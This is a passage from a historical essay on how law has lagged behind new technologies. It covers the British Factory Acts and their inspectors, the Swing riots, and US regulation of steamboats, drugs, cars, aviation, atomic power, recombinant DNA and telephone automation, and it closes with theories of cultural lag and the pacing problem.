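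Farmers chose where to put the machines, so this figure could mislead. Caprettini and Voth therefore use soil as an instrumental variable, in the same way as the steep rivers in the invented example earlier. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers preferred to sow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives

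0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

riots for each additional machine, which is 16 times the simple estimate.

Caprettini and Voth give several reasons why the simple estimate may be too low. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so the places most inclined to riot would have had few of them. Other differences between parishes may have hidden part of the effect. The newspapers also missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these, or 11%, had advertised one. Many parishes recorded without a machine must have had one, which blurs the comparison.

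The missing machines also distort the larger estimate. If the records include only about one machine in nine, the real difference in machines between light and heavy soils was about nine times 0.034, and the estimated effect of each machine falls from 6.4 riots to about 0.7. This correction removes most of the gap between the two estimates, but it is rough because it assumes that the 11% recording rate applies everywhere and that newspapers omitted machines equally often on every kind of soil.

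The estimate also implies more riots than took place. The data contain about 600 machines, which at 6.4 riots each would have caused some 3,800 riots, but there were only about 3,000. Correcting for missing machines does not change the total, because it raises the number of machines in the same proportion as it lowers the effect of each. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 9.5 riots per machine, and even at the lower end, machines would have caused nearly two thirds of the riots. That may be true, or soil may also have affected the riots in some way other than through machines. Wheat districts might, for instance, have depended more on labourers hired by the day, who would suffer most in a bad winter.

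Caprettini and Voth looked for such differences. They found no clear connection between soil and population density, occupations or spending on poor relief, and parishes with light soil had no more unrest than others before 1830. The last check is a little weak because their record for the seven decades before the riots contains only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines. Even so, there is good evidence that threshing machines helped to cause the riots, but the figure of 6.4 is too uncertain to measure how much unrest a machine produces.

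The association between machines and riots varied greatly with local conditions. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, where labourers could look for other work, as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on the smaller groups. The results suggest that the harm a machine did in a village depended on what else people there could live on.

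### Soldiers before inspectors

The government needed no new institutions to put down machine-breaking, because Britain already had an army and criminal courts. From 1811 textile workers known as Luddites smashed stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, and the attacks soon spread to other machines in Yorkshire and Lancashire. Early in 1812, about a year after the attacks began, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Army units also ended the Swing riots, after which a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them.

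Mill-owners' treatment of children worried the authorities long before the Luddites appeared. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) traces the concern to 1784, when Manchester magistrates resolved not to approve apprenticeships in mills that worked children at night or for more than ten hours a day. The authorities recognised this harm early, whereas they took decades to recognise the harm from asbestos.

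The first law followed 18 years later. Sir Robert Peel, a mill-owner and member of Parliament, had found gross mismanagement in his own factories and said he had no time to correct it. His Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day, phased out their night work, and required owners to give them some schooling and a yearly suit of clothes. It passed with little opposition, partly because Parliament saw it as an addition to the Poor Law, under which parishes sent orphans and pauper children to the mills.

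Parliament left enforcement to local magistrates, who were to appoint two unpaid visitors from among themselves and the clergy. The historian Joanna Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many counties appointed visitors at first, but the appointments declined and few visitors sent in reports. In 1819 a House of Lords committee documented that owners were increasingly failing to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept registering theirs.

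Changes in technology also made the Act less effective. Early mills stood beside rivers in remote valleys, where labour was scarce and owners relied on parish apprentices. Steam engines allowed owners to build in towns and hire local children, whom the Act's limit on hours did not protect because they were not apprentices. Hutchins and Harrison find that magistrates who did visit the mills soon discovered they had no authority over these children.

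Robert Owen had shortened the working day at his own mill and reported that it cost him very little. He proposed a bill that would have covered all the main textile trades, banned work under the age of ten, limited everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day, and created paid inspectors. Manufacturers argued that regulation would drive the trade abroad, and some witnesses said that children would starve without the wages. The Act that Parliament passed in 1819 applied only to cotton mills. It set the minimum age at nine, allowed children under 16 to work twelve hours a day, and again left enforcement to the magistrates, although 16 years of experience had shown that this did not work.

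Further Acts in 1825 and 1831 barred magistrates from hearing cases if they or their close relatives owned mills. They also cut the time for making a complaint from three months to three weeks. Only people inside a mill could see what happened there, but a worker who testified against an employer could expect to lose the job and find no other in the district. Many adult workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. In 70 Lancashire mills, about half the workers under 18 were paid by other workers, usually spinners who needed child assistants and earned more if the children stayed late.

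Parliament already knew how to use inspectors in the textile trades. Under the Worsted Acts, which by 1791 applied to nearly a third of English counties, committees of manufacturers directed inspectors who prosecuted hand spinners for embezzlement and short measure. Convictions for short measure rose at least fiftyfold in a generation. Employers organised this inspection themselves, and it protected their property. Mill children had no such backers in 1802 or 1819, so their lack of inspectors reflects who had influence in Parliament as much as what the state was able to do.

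### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

Mill children found more powerful allies after 1830. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory who campaigned against colonial slavery, wrote a series of newspaper letters comparing the treatment of children in local mills to slavery. Michael Sadler, another Tory, introduced a bill for a ten-hour day and chaired a committee that collected evidence of long hours and cruelty. Mill-owners thought the committee unfair and demanded a new inquiry. The resulting royal commission reported after about two months that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative". Some of the larger manufacturers asked the commission for inspectors, mainly so that rival firms would have to keep the same hours.

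The Factory Act of 1833 covered most textile mills. It banned children under nine from all of them except silk mills, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and limited those under 18 to twelve hours a day. It also created four inspectors, who could enter any working factory, question witnesses, make binding rules and judge cases like magistrates. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* puts the number of mills at 4,000 and concludes that owners widely evaded the law. With a thousand mills per inspector, visiting each mill once would have taken more than a year, even at three visits every working day.

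The inspectors also lacked reliable proof of children's ages. The Act set limits by age, but England did not begin compulsory registration of births until 1837. Parents brought altered entries from family Bibles or overstated their children's ages. The Act accepted a doctor's certificate that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, and inspectors received certificates issued by dentists and cow-doctors. In Glasgow, one boy collected certificates from several doctors and sold them for a shilling or two each. Robert Rickards, the inspector for Manchester, responded by accepting certificates only from surgeons he named. The Home Secretary at first refused to support him, then gave way, and the other inspectors copied the system.

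Staffing was another weakness. Ian Cawood's *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (2020) describes how ministers filled the inspectors' posts through political connections. Inspectors had to pay for travel and lodging out of their salary of £1,000 a year, and in the early years they often stayed and dined with the mill-owners they were supposed to police. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, had five assistants by the end of 1836. One was slow to hand over money from fines, and another seems to have pocketed it. Cawood adds that the government had strong support from factory owners and was not especially keen to enforce its own Act.

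Enforcement still improved. In 1840 Horner told a parliamentary committee that perhaps nine mills in ten kept to the twelve-hour limit for those aged 13 to 18. He was judging his own department, but he also admitted that the shorter day for younger children was much harder to police. Neighbours could see lighted windows when a mill worked late, but could not tell how long a particular child had been inside. Owners could also move children in and out during a fifteen-hour working day, so an inspector never knew who was due a rest.

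Historians disagree about whether the early prosecutions were successful. A. E. Peacock (1984) argued that those from 1833 to 1855 were, and Peter Bartrip questioned that conclusion in *Success or failure?* (1985). Even a high conviction rate would reveal little about the offences that inspectors missed or chose not to prosecute. Penalties could be very light. In a list of cases published by The National Archives, a Burnley employer who had taken on two young people without certificates paid a £3 fine and £1 in costs, and escaped a second summons "in consideration of the state of trade". Six decades after the 1833 Act, enforcement was clearly routine. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told Parliament that there were 3,220 cases in 1894, of which magistrates dismissed only 75.

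Bernice Martin concludes in *Leonard Horner* that Horner and his colleagues made the experiment succeed without causing the economic ruin their opponents had predicted. That is a fair verdict on Horner's 26 years of service as a whole, but less so on the first ten. If regular enforcement began in the 1840s, it came around forty years after the first Act and sixty after the Manchester magistrates had recognised the problem.

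### Extending the law, 1842 to 1878

Parliament could act quickly when a harm was shocking enough. In the spring of 1842 a commission reported that women and girls in some coal mines crawled on all fours, harnessed by a chain to trucks of coal. Parliament banned women and young children from working underground that year, before it had limited women's hours in factories.

The inspectors' reports shaped the next Factory Act, in 1844. Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to women and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. Children now worked half the day and spent the other half at school, although the minimum age fell from nine to eight. Young people and women had to take their meals at the same time, and their working day counted from when the first of them started, which made it harder to hide overwork by moving people around. The Act also removed the inspectors' powers as magistrates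 and gave them an office and a clerk.

In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours' work a day. *The Times* did not think that many members had changed their minds since the last debate. Opponents had always argued that the country could not do without the last two hours of work, but trade was so poor in 1847 that many mills did not have ten hours of work a day. Some owners then went back to working people in shifting relays, so Parliament had to pass another Act in 1850 to fix the times between which women and young people could work.

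The inspectorate had meanwhile become more professional. Its first clerk, Alexander Redgrave, started in 1844 and rose to full inspector by 1852. Cawood finds that by 1856 the factory office had stricter entry tests for junior staff than almost any other department. Building a competent service had taken more than twenty years, which fits Besley and Persson's point that a government must meet new needs with the capacity it inherited.

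Parliament took much longer to regulate other industries. It added printworks, bleaching, dyeing and lace-making between 1845 and 1861, potteries in 1864, and most other factories and workshops in 1867. It made local authorities responsible for inspecting workshops, but they mostly failed to do it, and in 1871 Parliament transferred the work to the factory inspectors. In a preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book, the socialist writer Sidney Webb explains that each law dealt with a single proven evil and left identical evils in other trades alone. He thought this made progress slow and uneven, but that the House of Commons would not have accepted any other method.

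In 1878 a single statute brought these rules together. UK Parliament's *1878 Factory Workshop Act* has headings for approved surgeons, registers of workers, notices on factory walls and a public clock to settle the hours. Parliament or the inspectors had first introduced most of these measures, each to stop a particular kind of cheating. The Act also provided compensation for people injured by unfenced machinery, but a general law on injuries at work came later.

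Parliament would probably not have introduced inspectors any sooner if the mills had spread more slowly, because it rejected Owen's proposal for inspectors after hearing years of evidence.

### The Poor Law

When mechanisation began, English parishes already supported people who could not support themselves, through a local tax they had collected since the reign of Elizabeth I. A labourer who lost work to a machine could apply for this relief under existing law. In 1803, a sample of 1,251 parishes spent an average of about 14 shillings per inhabitant on relief.

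The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun compared English counties and argued that poor relief reduced violent unrest and so made economic change easier. This is plausible, since a family with some income in winter has less reason to turn to violence. But the effect is hard to measure, because magistrates who feared a riot might raise spending to prevent it, and a bad harvest would increase both relief and unrest. Both would make relief look less effective than it was.

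The Swing riots show the limits of relief. They were concentrated in the south and east, and one of the worst-affected counties was Berkshire, where magistrates at Speenhamland had drawn up a well-known scale in 1795 for topping up low wages from parish funds. Allen remarks that this kind of relief paid men to stay in the countryside and reduced migration to the towns. If so, it kept labourers far from other jobs, where Caprettini and Voth find that machines led to the most unrest. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test whether anger at the Poor Law itself contributed to the riots. Relief probably prevented a good deal of hunger, but it is unknown how many riots it prevented, or whether it prevented any in 1830.

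The Poor Law also supplied some of the children whom the Factory Acts tried to protect. Parish officials paid employers a premium to take pauper children and often did not ask what happened to them afterwards. In 1801 a court sentenced a man named Jouvaux to twelve months' hard labour for beating and overworking an apprentice. Parish officials had given him sixteen children, who shared two beds, although he was too poor to run a business properly. The children did embroidery, a trade that had hardly been mechanised. Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the factories took over an existing system of child labour, which careless poor relief had helped to create.

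In 1834, four years after the Swing riots began, Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which aimed to stop relief payments to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. Parishes had been raising money for relief for more than two centuries, so the state had the capacity to provide it. Parliament restricted relief because it thought the payments were too expensive and discouraged work. The Act reduced the protection available to labourers while machines were still spreading.

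### Riots and the Reform Act

The Swing riots may also have helped to reform Parliament. Before 1832 only a small minority of men could vote, and some large industrial towns had no members. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) compared English constituencies and found that those with more Swing riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. They argue that voters who had seen the violence up close preferred sharing some power to risking a revolution. The Parliament elected that year passed the Great Reform Act in 1832, which gave seats to the industrial towns and the vote to more of the middle class.

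UK Parliament's history of the 1833 Factory Act says that the battle over the vote and the campaign against slavery strengthened the will to regulate factories. Threshing machines may therefore have led to riots, the riots to a wider vote, and the wider vote to the first factory inspectors, though each step is less certain than the one before. The ten-hour campaign had started independently in the textile towns, and Sadler, its leader in Parliament, lost his seat in the first election under the new rules. Large manufacturers who wanted to restrain their competitors also did much to bring about the inspectorate.

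If the riots brought about reform, the rioters gained little from it. The reformed Parliament created inspectors to protect children in mills in 1833, but its 1834 poor law was meant to make farm labourers enter a workhouse to get relief. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

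## Technologies regulated late, early or in time, 1838 to 1976

Britain regulated its mills late and inspected them properly even later. Some new technologies followed the same course in the United States, but the federal government regulated others before they did much harm. Seven American cases cover most of the range from late to early regulation: steamboat boilers, medicines, cars, airlines, atomic power, recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) and the automatic telephone exchanges that replaced human operators.

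The table dates all seven technologies by the same criteria. Wide use begins when a technology is on general sale or in regular service in several states. Recognised harm dates from the year federal officials or members of Congress first responded with an inquiry, bill or report to deaths, serious injuries or job losses affecting at least ten people. The binding rule is the first general federal law or regulation aimed at that harm. Funded enforcement begins when government-paid staff start checking compliance.

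| Technology | Wide use | Recognised harm | Binding rule | Funded enforcement | From harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | about 1817 | 1824 | 1838 | 1852 | 14 years |
| Medicines sold without safety tests | before 1850 | 1933 | 1938 | 1938 | 5 years |
| Cars | about 1910 | 1924 | 1966 | 1968 | 42 years |
| Passenger airlines | about 1928 | 1929 | 1926 | 1926 | rule 3 years earlier |
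| Atomic power | 1960 | none on this scale | 1946 | 1947 | rule first |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | none confirmed | 1976 | 1976 | rule first |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | 1920s | 1933 | none | none | no rule |

Harm came before the rule in three cases, the rule came first in three, and the operators' job losses never led to a rule. These counts cannot establish what usually happens, because the cases are well known and some were chosen because they looked like exceptions. Even if four of seven randomly chosen technologies had done harm before any rule applied, the true share among all technologies could be anywhere from about 18% to 90% (95% confidence interval). The three cases in which the rule came first do refute the claim that law always follows harm, and comparing all seven can suggest what makes an early response possible.

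The dates also depend on how one defines each case. Crashes had been killing mail pilots and stunt flyers for years before 1926, so a row covering all flying would list harm before regulation.

### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions plagued the steamboat trade from 1816, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper. Congress took up the problem in 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. It passed a safety law in 1838 and created a government-funded inspection service in 1852. The three delays were therefore

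recognition: 1824 − 1816 = 8 years

legislation: 1838 − 1824 = 14 years

enforcement: 1852 − 1838 = 14 years

or 36 years altogether.

Part of the legislative delay was spent finding out why boilers burst. The *Helen McGregor* disaster killed about 60 people in 1830 and led the Treasury to pay for a study by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994). Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and boatmen went on arguing about the cause for another decade.

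Politics caused the rest of the delay. Steamboat owners opposed regulation, and many members of Congress doubted that they had the constitutional power to interfere with private property. Bills failed in 1824 and 1832. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a law within months.

The U.S. Congress required the new inspectors to be "skilled and competent" and to have no stake in making engines or boilers. But their only income from the job was the $5 boat owners paid for each inspection, so an inspector who failed too many boilers could expect to lose customers. The law also gave no standard for judging a boiler safe. Inspections were often careless or fraudulent.

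The law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 corrected most of this. It created nine supervising inspectors (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*), and the government now paid for inspections. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could license engineers and pilots. A passenger steamboat could not get its papers until it complied with the law. Western owners had themselves asked for government-funded inspection. They also persuaded Congress to drop a clause from 1838 that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

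Langlois and colleagues tested the 1838 and 1852 steamboat laws against the record of explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Steamboats were already becoming safer. Explosions per million person-miles fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and 1847–1851, while traffic grew enormously. After allowing for this trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, they found no effect from the 1838 law. The 1852 law was associated with a further drop of about 65% in the explosion rate and 83% in the death rate.

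Some of that drop may have had other causes. Around 1850, boat owners were also adopting better water gauges, stronger boiler heads and a pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was stopped, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents distributed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers exploded. The estimates also rest on only 36 yearly observations. The contrast between the two laws is still good evidence that enforcement mattered more than having a law at all. The rates that Langlois and colleagues give imply about 1,560 deaths from explosions on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852, when the weak law was in force. If proper inspection would have prevented even half of those deaths, nearly 800 people died because enforcement was delayed.

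*Steamboat Act of 1852*, a reference article, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That figure probably includes deaths on other waters, or from fires and collisions, because the western-river rates imply about 240 deaths for the whole of 1852.

### Medicines

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but a company could still sell a dangerous one if the label was accurate. *Part II*, a chapter in the Food and Drug Administration's official history, describes the agency's exhibit of harmful or useless products that were legal under the act, including a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and painfully. A bill to replace the law then spent five years in Congress.

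In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a successful new drug for infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its safety, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, gives dates precise enough to measure the response in days. The first shipments left in early September. Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and a New York doctor alerted the FDA on 14 October. President Roosevelt signed a new law on 25 June 1938, so

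recognition: early September to 14 October = about 6 weeks

legislation: 14 October to 25 June = 254 days

enforcement: almost none, because the FDA already had inspectors.

The law took longer than it seems, because the bill was already before Congress. The five years in the table start in 1933, when the FDA began pressing for it. The deaths got the stalled bill passed and led Congress to strengthen its section on drugs. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes a lasting change in the agency's work, from confiscating bad drugs to evaluating new ones.

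The recall also depended on capacity the government had already built. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, going through thousands of sales slips and tracking down 200 salesmen. With state and local officials, they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons shipped. The FDA's legal authority was much weaker, because it could seize the medicine only on the grounds that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to ensure its recovery.

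The 1938 law was in force when thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to accept the company's evidence of safety. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA confirmed only 17 cases in the United States. For this drug, an effective rule preceded the harm, and Congress had passed it because of an earlier disaster.

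The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for trials with little supervision. Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors with thalidomide in this way. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Once again it used a bill already under discussion, which had grown out of an inquiry into drug prices.

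### Cars

By 1924, when Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover called a national conference on road safety, cars were killing close to 20,000 Americans a year. States had been passing speed limits and licensing drivers for two decades. No law required manufacturers to meet general safety standards until the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, although Congress had passed narrow laws on brake fluid and seat belts a few years earlier. The first standards for new cars took effect in 1968.

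The delay was long partly because people believed accidents were the driver's fault. Most fatal crashes killed one or two people, and investigators could nearly always find a mistake by the driver. From the 1940s, doctors and engineers argued that a better-designed car would let more people survive the same mistake. The lawyer Ralph Nader made this case to a wide public in 1965 in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the act within six months.

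Driving had already become much safer per mile. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures in which deaths fell from 0.182 per million vehicle-miles in 1923–27 to 0.060 in 1957, a drop of two thirds without any federal rule on car design. Total deaths still rose to about 50,000 a year by 1966 because Americans were driving so much more. The death rate per mile fell only 8% between 1957 and 1967, then 39% over the next ten years. The new standards probably contributed to the faster decline, but so did the national speed limit of 1974 and better roads.

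The figures for boats and cars weaken one version of the claim that technology outruns the state, because engineers, owners and users made both technologies safer without waiting for federal law. But they also missed large safety gains, and the best evidence is that public inspection achieved some of these on the rivers.

### Conditions for an early response

Airlines are the clearest example of an industry that wanted rules. Investors had little reason to buy aircraft when the public thought flying was reckless, liability insurance was unavailable, and there were few airports or lighted routes. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The FAA, which now regulates American aviation, credits the act to industry leaders who believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926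 and about 173,000 in 1929.

Hoover called aviation the only industry that favoured being regulated. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, thinks this is not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted one another, defenders of states' rights feared federal control, and several earlier bills had failed. In September 1925 a naval airship crashed, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. In response, Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which reported in just over a month. He then pressed congressional leaders to pass its recommendations. Downs gives Coolidge most of the credit for the act. Industry support made early regulation possible, but Congress acted only after a political crisis.

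The new regulator hired its staff before it had detailed rules to enforce. According to the FAA, the first federal aviation inspector started work on 6 December 1926 and immediately helped draft the safety regulations, which came out on 31 December. Pilots and aircraft in interstate commerce now needed licences, and failing to apply could bring a $500 fine. The rules did not prevent every disaster, and in March 1929 an airliner crash at Newark, New Jersey, killed 14 people.

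The US government built atomic energy technology itself during the Second World War, so it did not have to catch up with private industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission control of the plants and of all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and commercial power stations were operating in several states by 1960.

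State ownership worked much less well when the state's own programme caused the harm. The Public Health Service began studying miners who dug uranium for the government in 1950, and by the early 1960s it had found that they were dying of lung cancer at an unusually high rate. The Atomic Energy Commission maintained that it had no authority over mine safety, and the first federal limit on the miners' radiation exposure came only in 1967. A row for uranium mining would therefore show harm before regulation. The commission also promoted atomic power, and Congress did not give regulation to a separate agency until the 1970s.

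Scientists warned about the risks of recombinant DNA before anyone had fallen ill from it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk should have stricter safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on the same principle in June 1976. The first medicine made with recombinant DNA, insulin from engineered bacteria, went on sale in 1982.

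The small size of the field helped. Only a few dozen laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on grants that the NIH could withdraw if they broke the rules. Private companies complied voluntarily. It is unclear how much harm the guidelines prevented, because later experiments suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. The one possible disaster came in 1989, when a contaminated food supplement killed more than 30 Americans. Its Japanese manufacturer had used engineered bacteria, but it had also changed its filtering process, and investigators never settled which was to blame.

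A visible accident with a clear cause can also speed up the response. A single company had made all of the sulfanilamide elixir, and chemists identified the poison in it within days. Steamboat explosions were just as visible, but people disagreed about their cause for decades. Road crashes killed far more people, but each seemed to have its own explanation.

Rules are easier to enforce when there are few producers, but governments are no more willing to pass them. Three companies built about 90% of American-made cars in the 1960s, yet Congress took 42 years to regulate them. The industry was rich and well organised, and before 1966 it saw no benefit in federal standards. The airlines and the western steamboat owners, by contrast, expected public inspection to bring them customers or save them money.

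### Telephone operators

Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, began replacing them in 1919 with equipment that customers controlled by turning a dial. By 1940, 60% of its telephones worked this way.

A changeover to dial took only a few minutes and converted a small city all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the changeovers. They followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees that descendants had put online because most women changed their surname when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and compared both groups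 with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

The women who already had the job bore most of the loss. Ten years later, operators in the dial cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators. Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Automation also made the women who still had jobs about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

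Women who entered the labour market afterwards did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% after a changeover, which removed nearly 2% of young women's jobs in the city, but the share of young women in work did not detectably fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and more took lower-paid jobs in restaurants.

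The estimated change in young women's employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. Their wage data could also miss a rise or fall of up to 10%.

The government did little to bring this adjustment about. The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor published a report on displaced operators in 1933. But no state paid unemployment insurance before 1936, and Congress created no large retraining programme for workers who lost jobs to machines until 1962. Telephone companies asked local businesses to find work for the women. Of the 78 displaced operators the Bureau surveyed, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before.

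The slow pace of the change probably helped. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare, and as many as 40% of operators left in an ordinary year. At that rate, a company that stopped replacing them would have 36% of its operators left after two years and about 22% after three. That three-year reduction of 78% is close to the cut of up to 80% that AT&T's engineers expected in large cities. The real figures would differ, because older operators left less often and the switchboards needed staff until the last day. AT&T also converted its network city by city over nearly sixty years. *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW, reports that the number of operators at the company peaked at more than 350,000 only in the late 1940s.

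In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a changeover, because fewer businesses were hiring.

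## The theory that law lags behind technology, 1922 to 2026

William Ogburn published *Social Change* in 1922, just after a rapid change in American law on workplace injuries. Before 1910, no state had a general law in force that compensated injured workers whether or not the employer was at fault. By January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had one. Ogburn tried to measure how long overdue this change had been, and used the answer to support a general theory.

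### Ogburn's half-century

Ogburn separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions that help people live with those things. He argued that in modern societies the material part usually changes first. Cultural lag is the time the adaptive part takes to catch up, and people are worse off in the meantime. Ogburn thought rules could come first, but that this would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control".

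He chose industrial accidents as his main test. Before factories and railways, few people were injured at work, and those who were could sue a careless employer. As industry grew, judges in Britain and the United States let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Compensation laws removed the need for a lawsuit and made payment almost automatic.

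Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915, when nearly all the highly industrial states had compensation laws. The beginning was harder to date because nobody had counted early accidents. The census showed that about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. Ogburn applied a death rate from 1913 of roughly one per thousand:

3,500,000 × 1/1,000 = 3,500 deaths a year

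He added about 100,000 injuries a year that kept a man from work for four weeks or longer. He thought this was more than enough to justify compensation, and concluded that the need had arisen between 1850 and 1870. The lag was therefore

1915 − 1870 = 45 years, or 1915 − 1850 = 65 years,

which he called about half a century. At the same death rate, some 300,000 men died at work between 1870 and 1910.

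The starting date is the weak part of this calculation because it depends on Ogburn's opinion of when the law should have changed. Germany adopted workers' compensation only in 1884, so American legislators in 1870 had no foreign system to copy. Counting from 1884 shortens the lag to 31 years. Ogburn recognized the general problem, writing that an existing arrangement seems to lag as soon as someone thinks of a better one. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept as subjective, but it survived because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

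Judges were also changing the law, although the word "lag" suggests that it stood still. The leading cases on the fellow-worker defence date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, early in the growth of industry, and they made the law worse for injured workers. Courts later struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Ogburn allowed for this kind of resistance. His list of causes includes conflict between classes, because workers needed the new laws while wealthier people expected to pay for them. It also includes practical obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every two years. Infrequent meetings might explain a few years of delay, but they are unlikely to explain several decades.

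### The control dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a reason why governments might be unable to avoid such delays. His control dilemma can be set out as an argument:

1. To control a technology well, a government has to know its harmful effects and be able to change it at a reasonable cost.
2. Nobody can predict the effects while the technology is new.
3. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.
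4. There is therefore no good time to control it.

The conclusion follows only if the second and third premises hold without exception. Collingridge wrote that technologies "often" become hard to control, so there may be a period when people know enough about a technology and changing it is still practical.

Asbestos fits the dilemma well, since the diseases it causes take so long to appear. Other cases fit less well. Biologists identified plausible dangers of recombinant DNA before anyone had fallen ill, although they probably overestimated them. Cars were already widespread in America by 1966, but the first federal safety standards took effect within two years. The standards applied to new cars and the old ones wore out, so Congress did not have to replace every car on the road. The drug law of 1938 dealt with the second premise by making companies produce evidence of safety before they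 sold a medicine.

The dilemma is therefore most serious when harm takes decades to appear and the product is hard to remove. Some later writers have used the dilemma to argue for strict controls at the start. But Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, because early controls would rest on the same poor predictions.

### The pacing problem

The best-known statement of the pacing problem came from a project at Arizona State University. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argue that law is falling further behind technology, partly because technology is speeding up and partly because legal institutions are slowing down. This goes beyond Ogburn, who said that a lag exists and is common in modern times.

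Gary Marchant's evidence on technology includes the doubling of computing power every year or two and a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of reading DNA over about a decade. Worldwide patent applications grew by 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, which would double them in about fifteen years. These figures show rapid technical progress, but they do not measure how many new harms or legal problems governments have to deal with, since a computer chip can double in speed without requiring a new law.

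Marchant describes two problems on the legal side. The first is that legislators write rules as if nothing will change. In 1990 Congress tied its requirements for areas with smog to the ozone standard then in force, although the law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. The agency changed it in 1997, and years of litigation followed.

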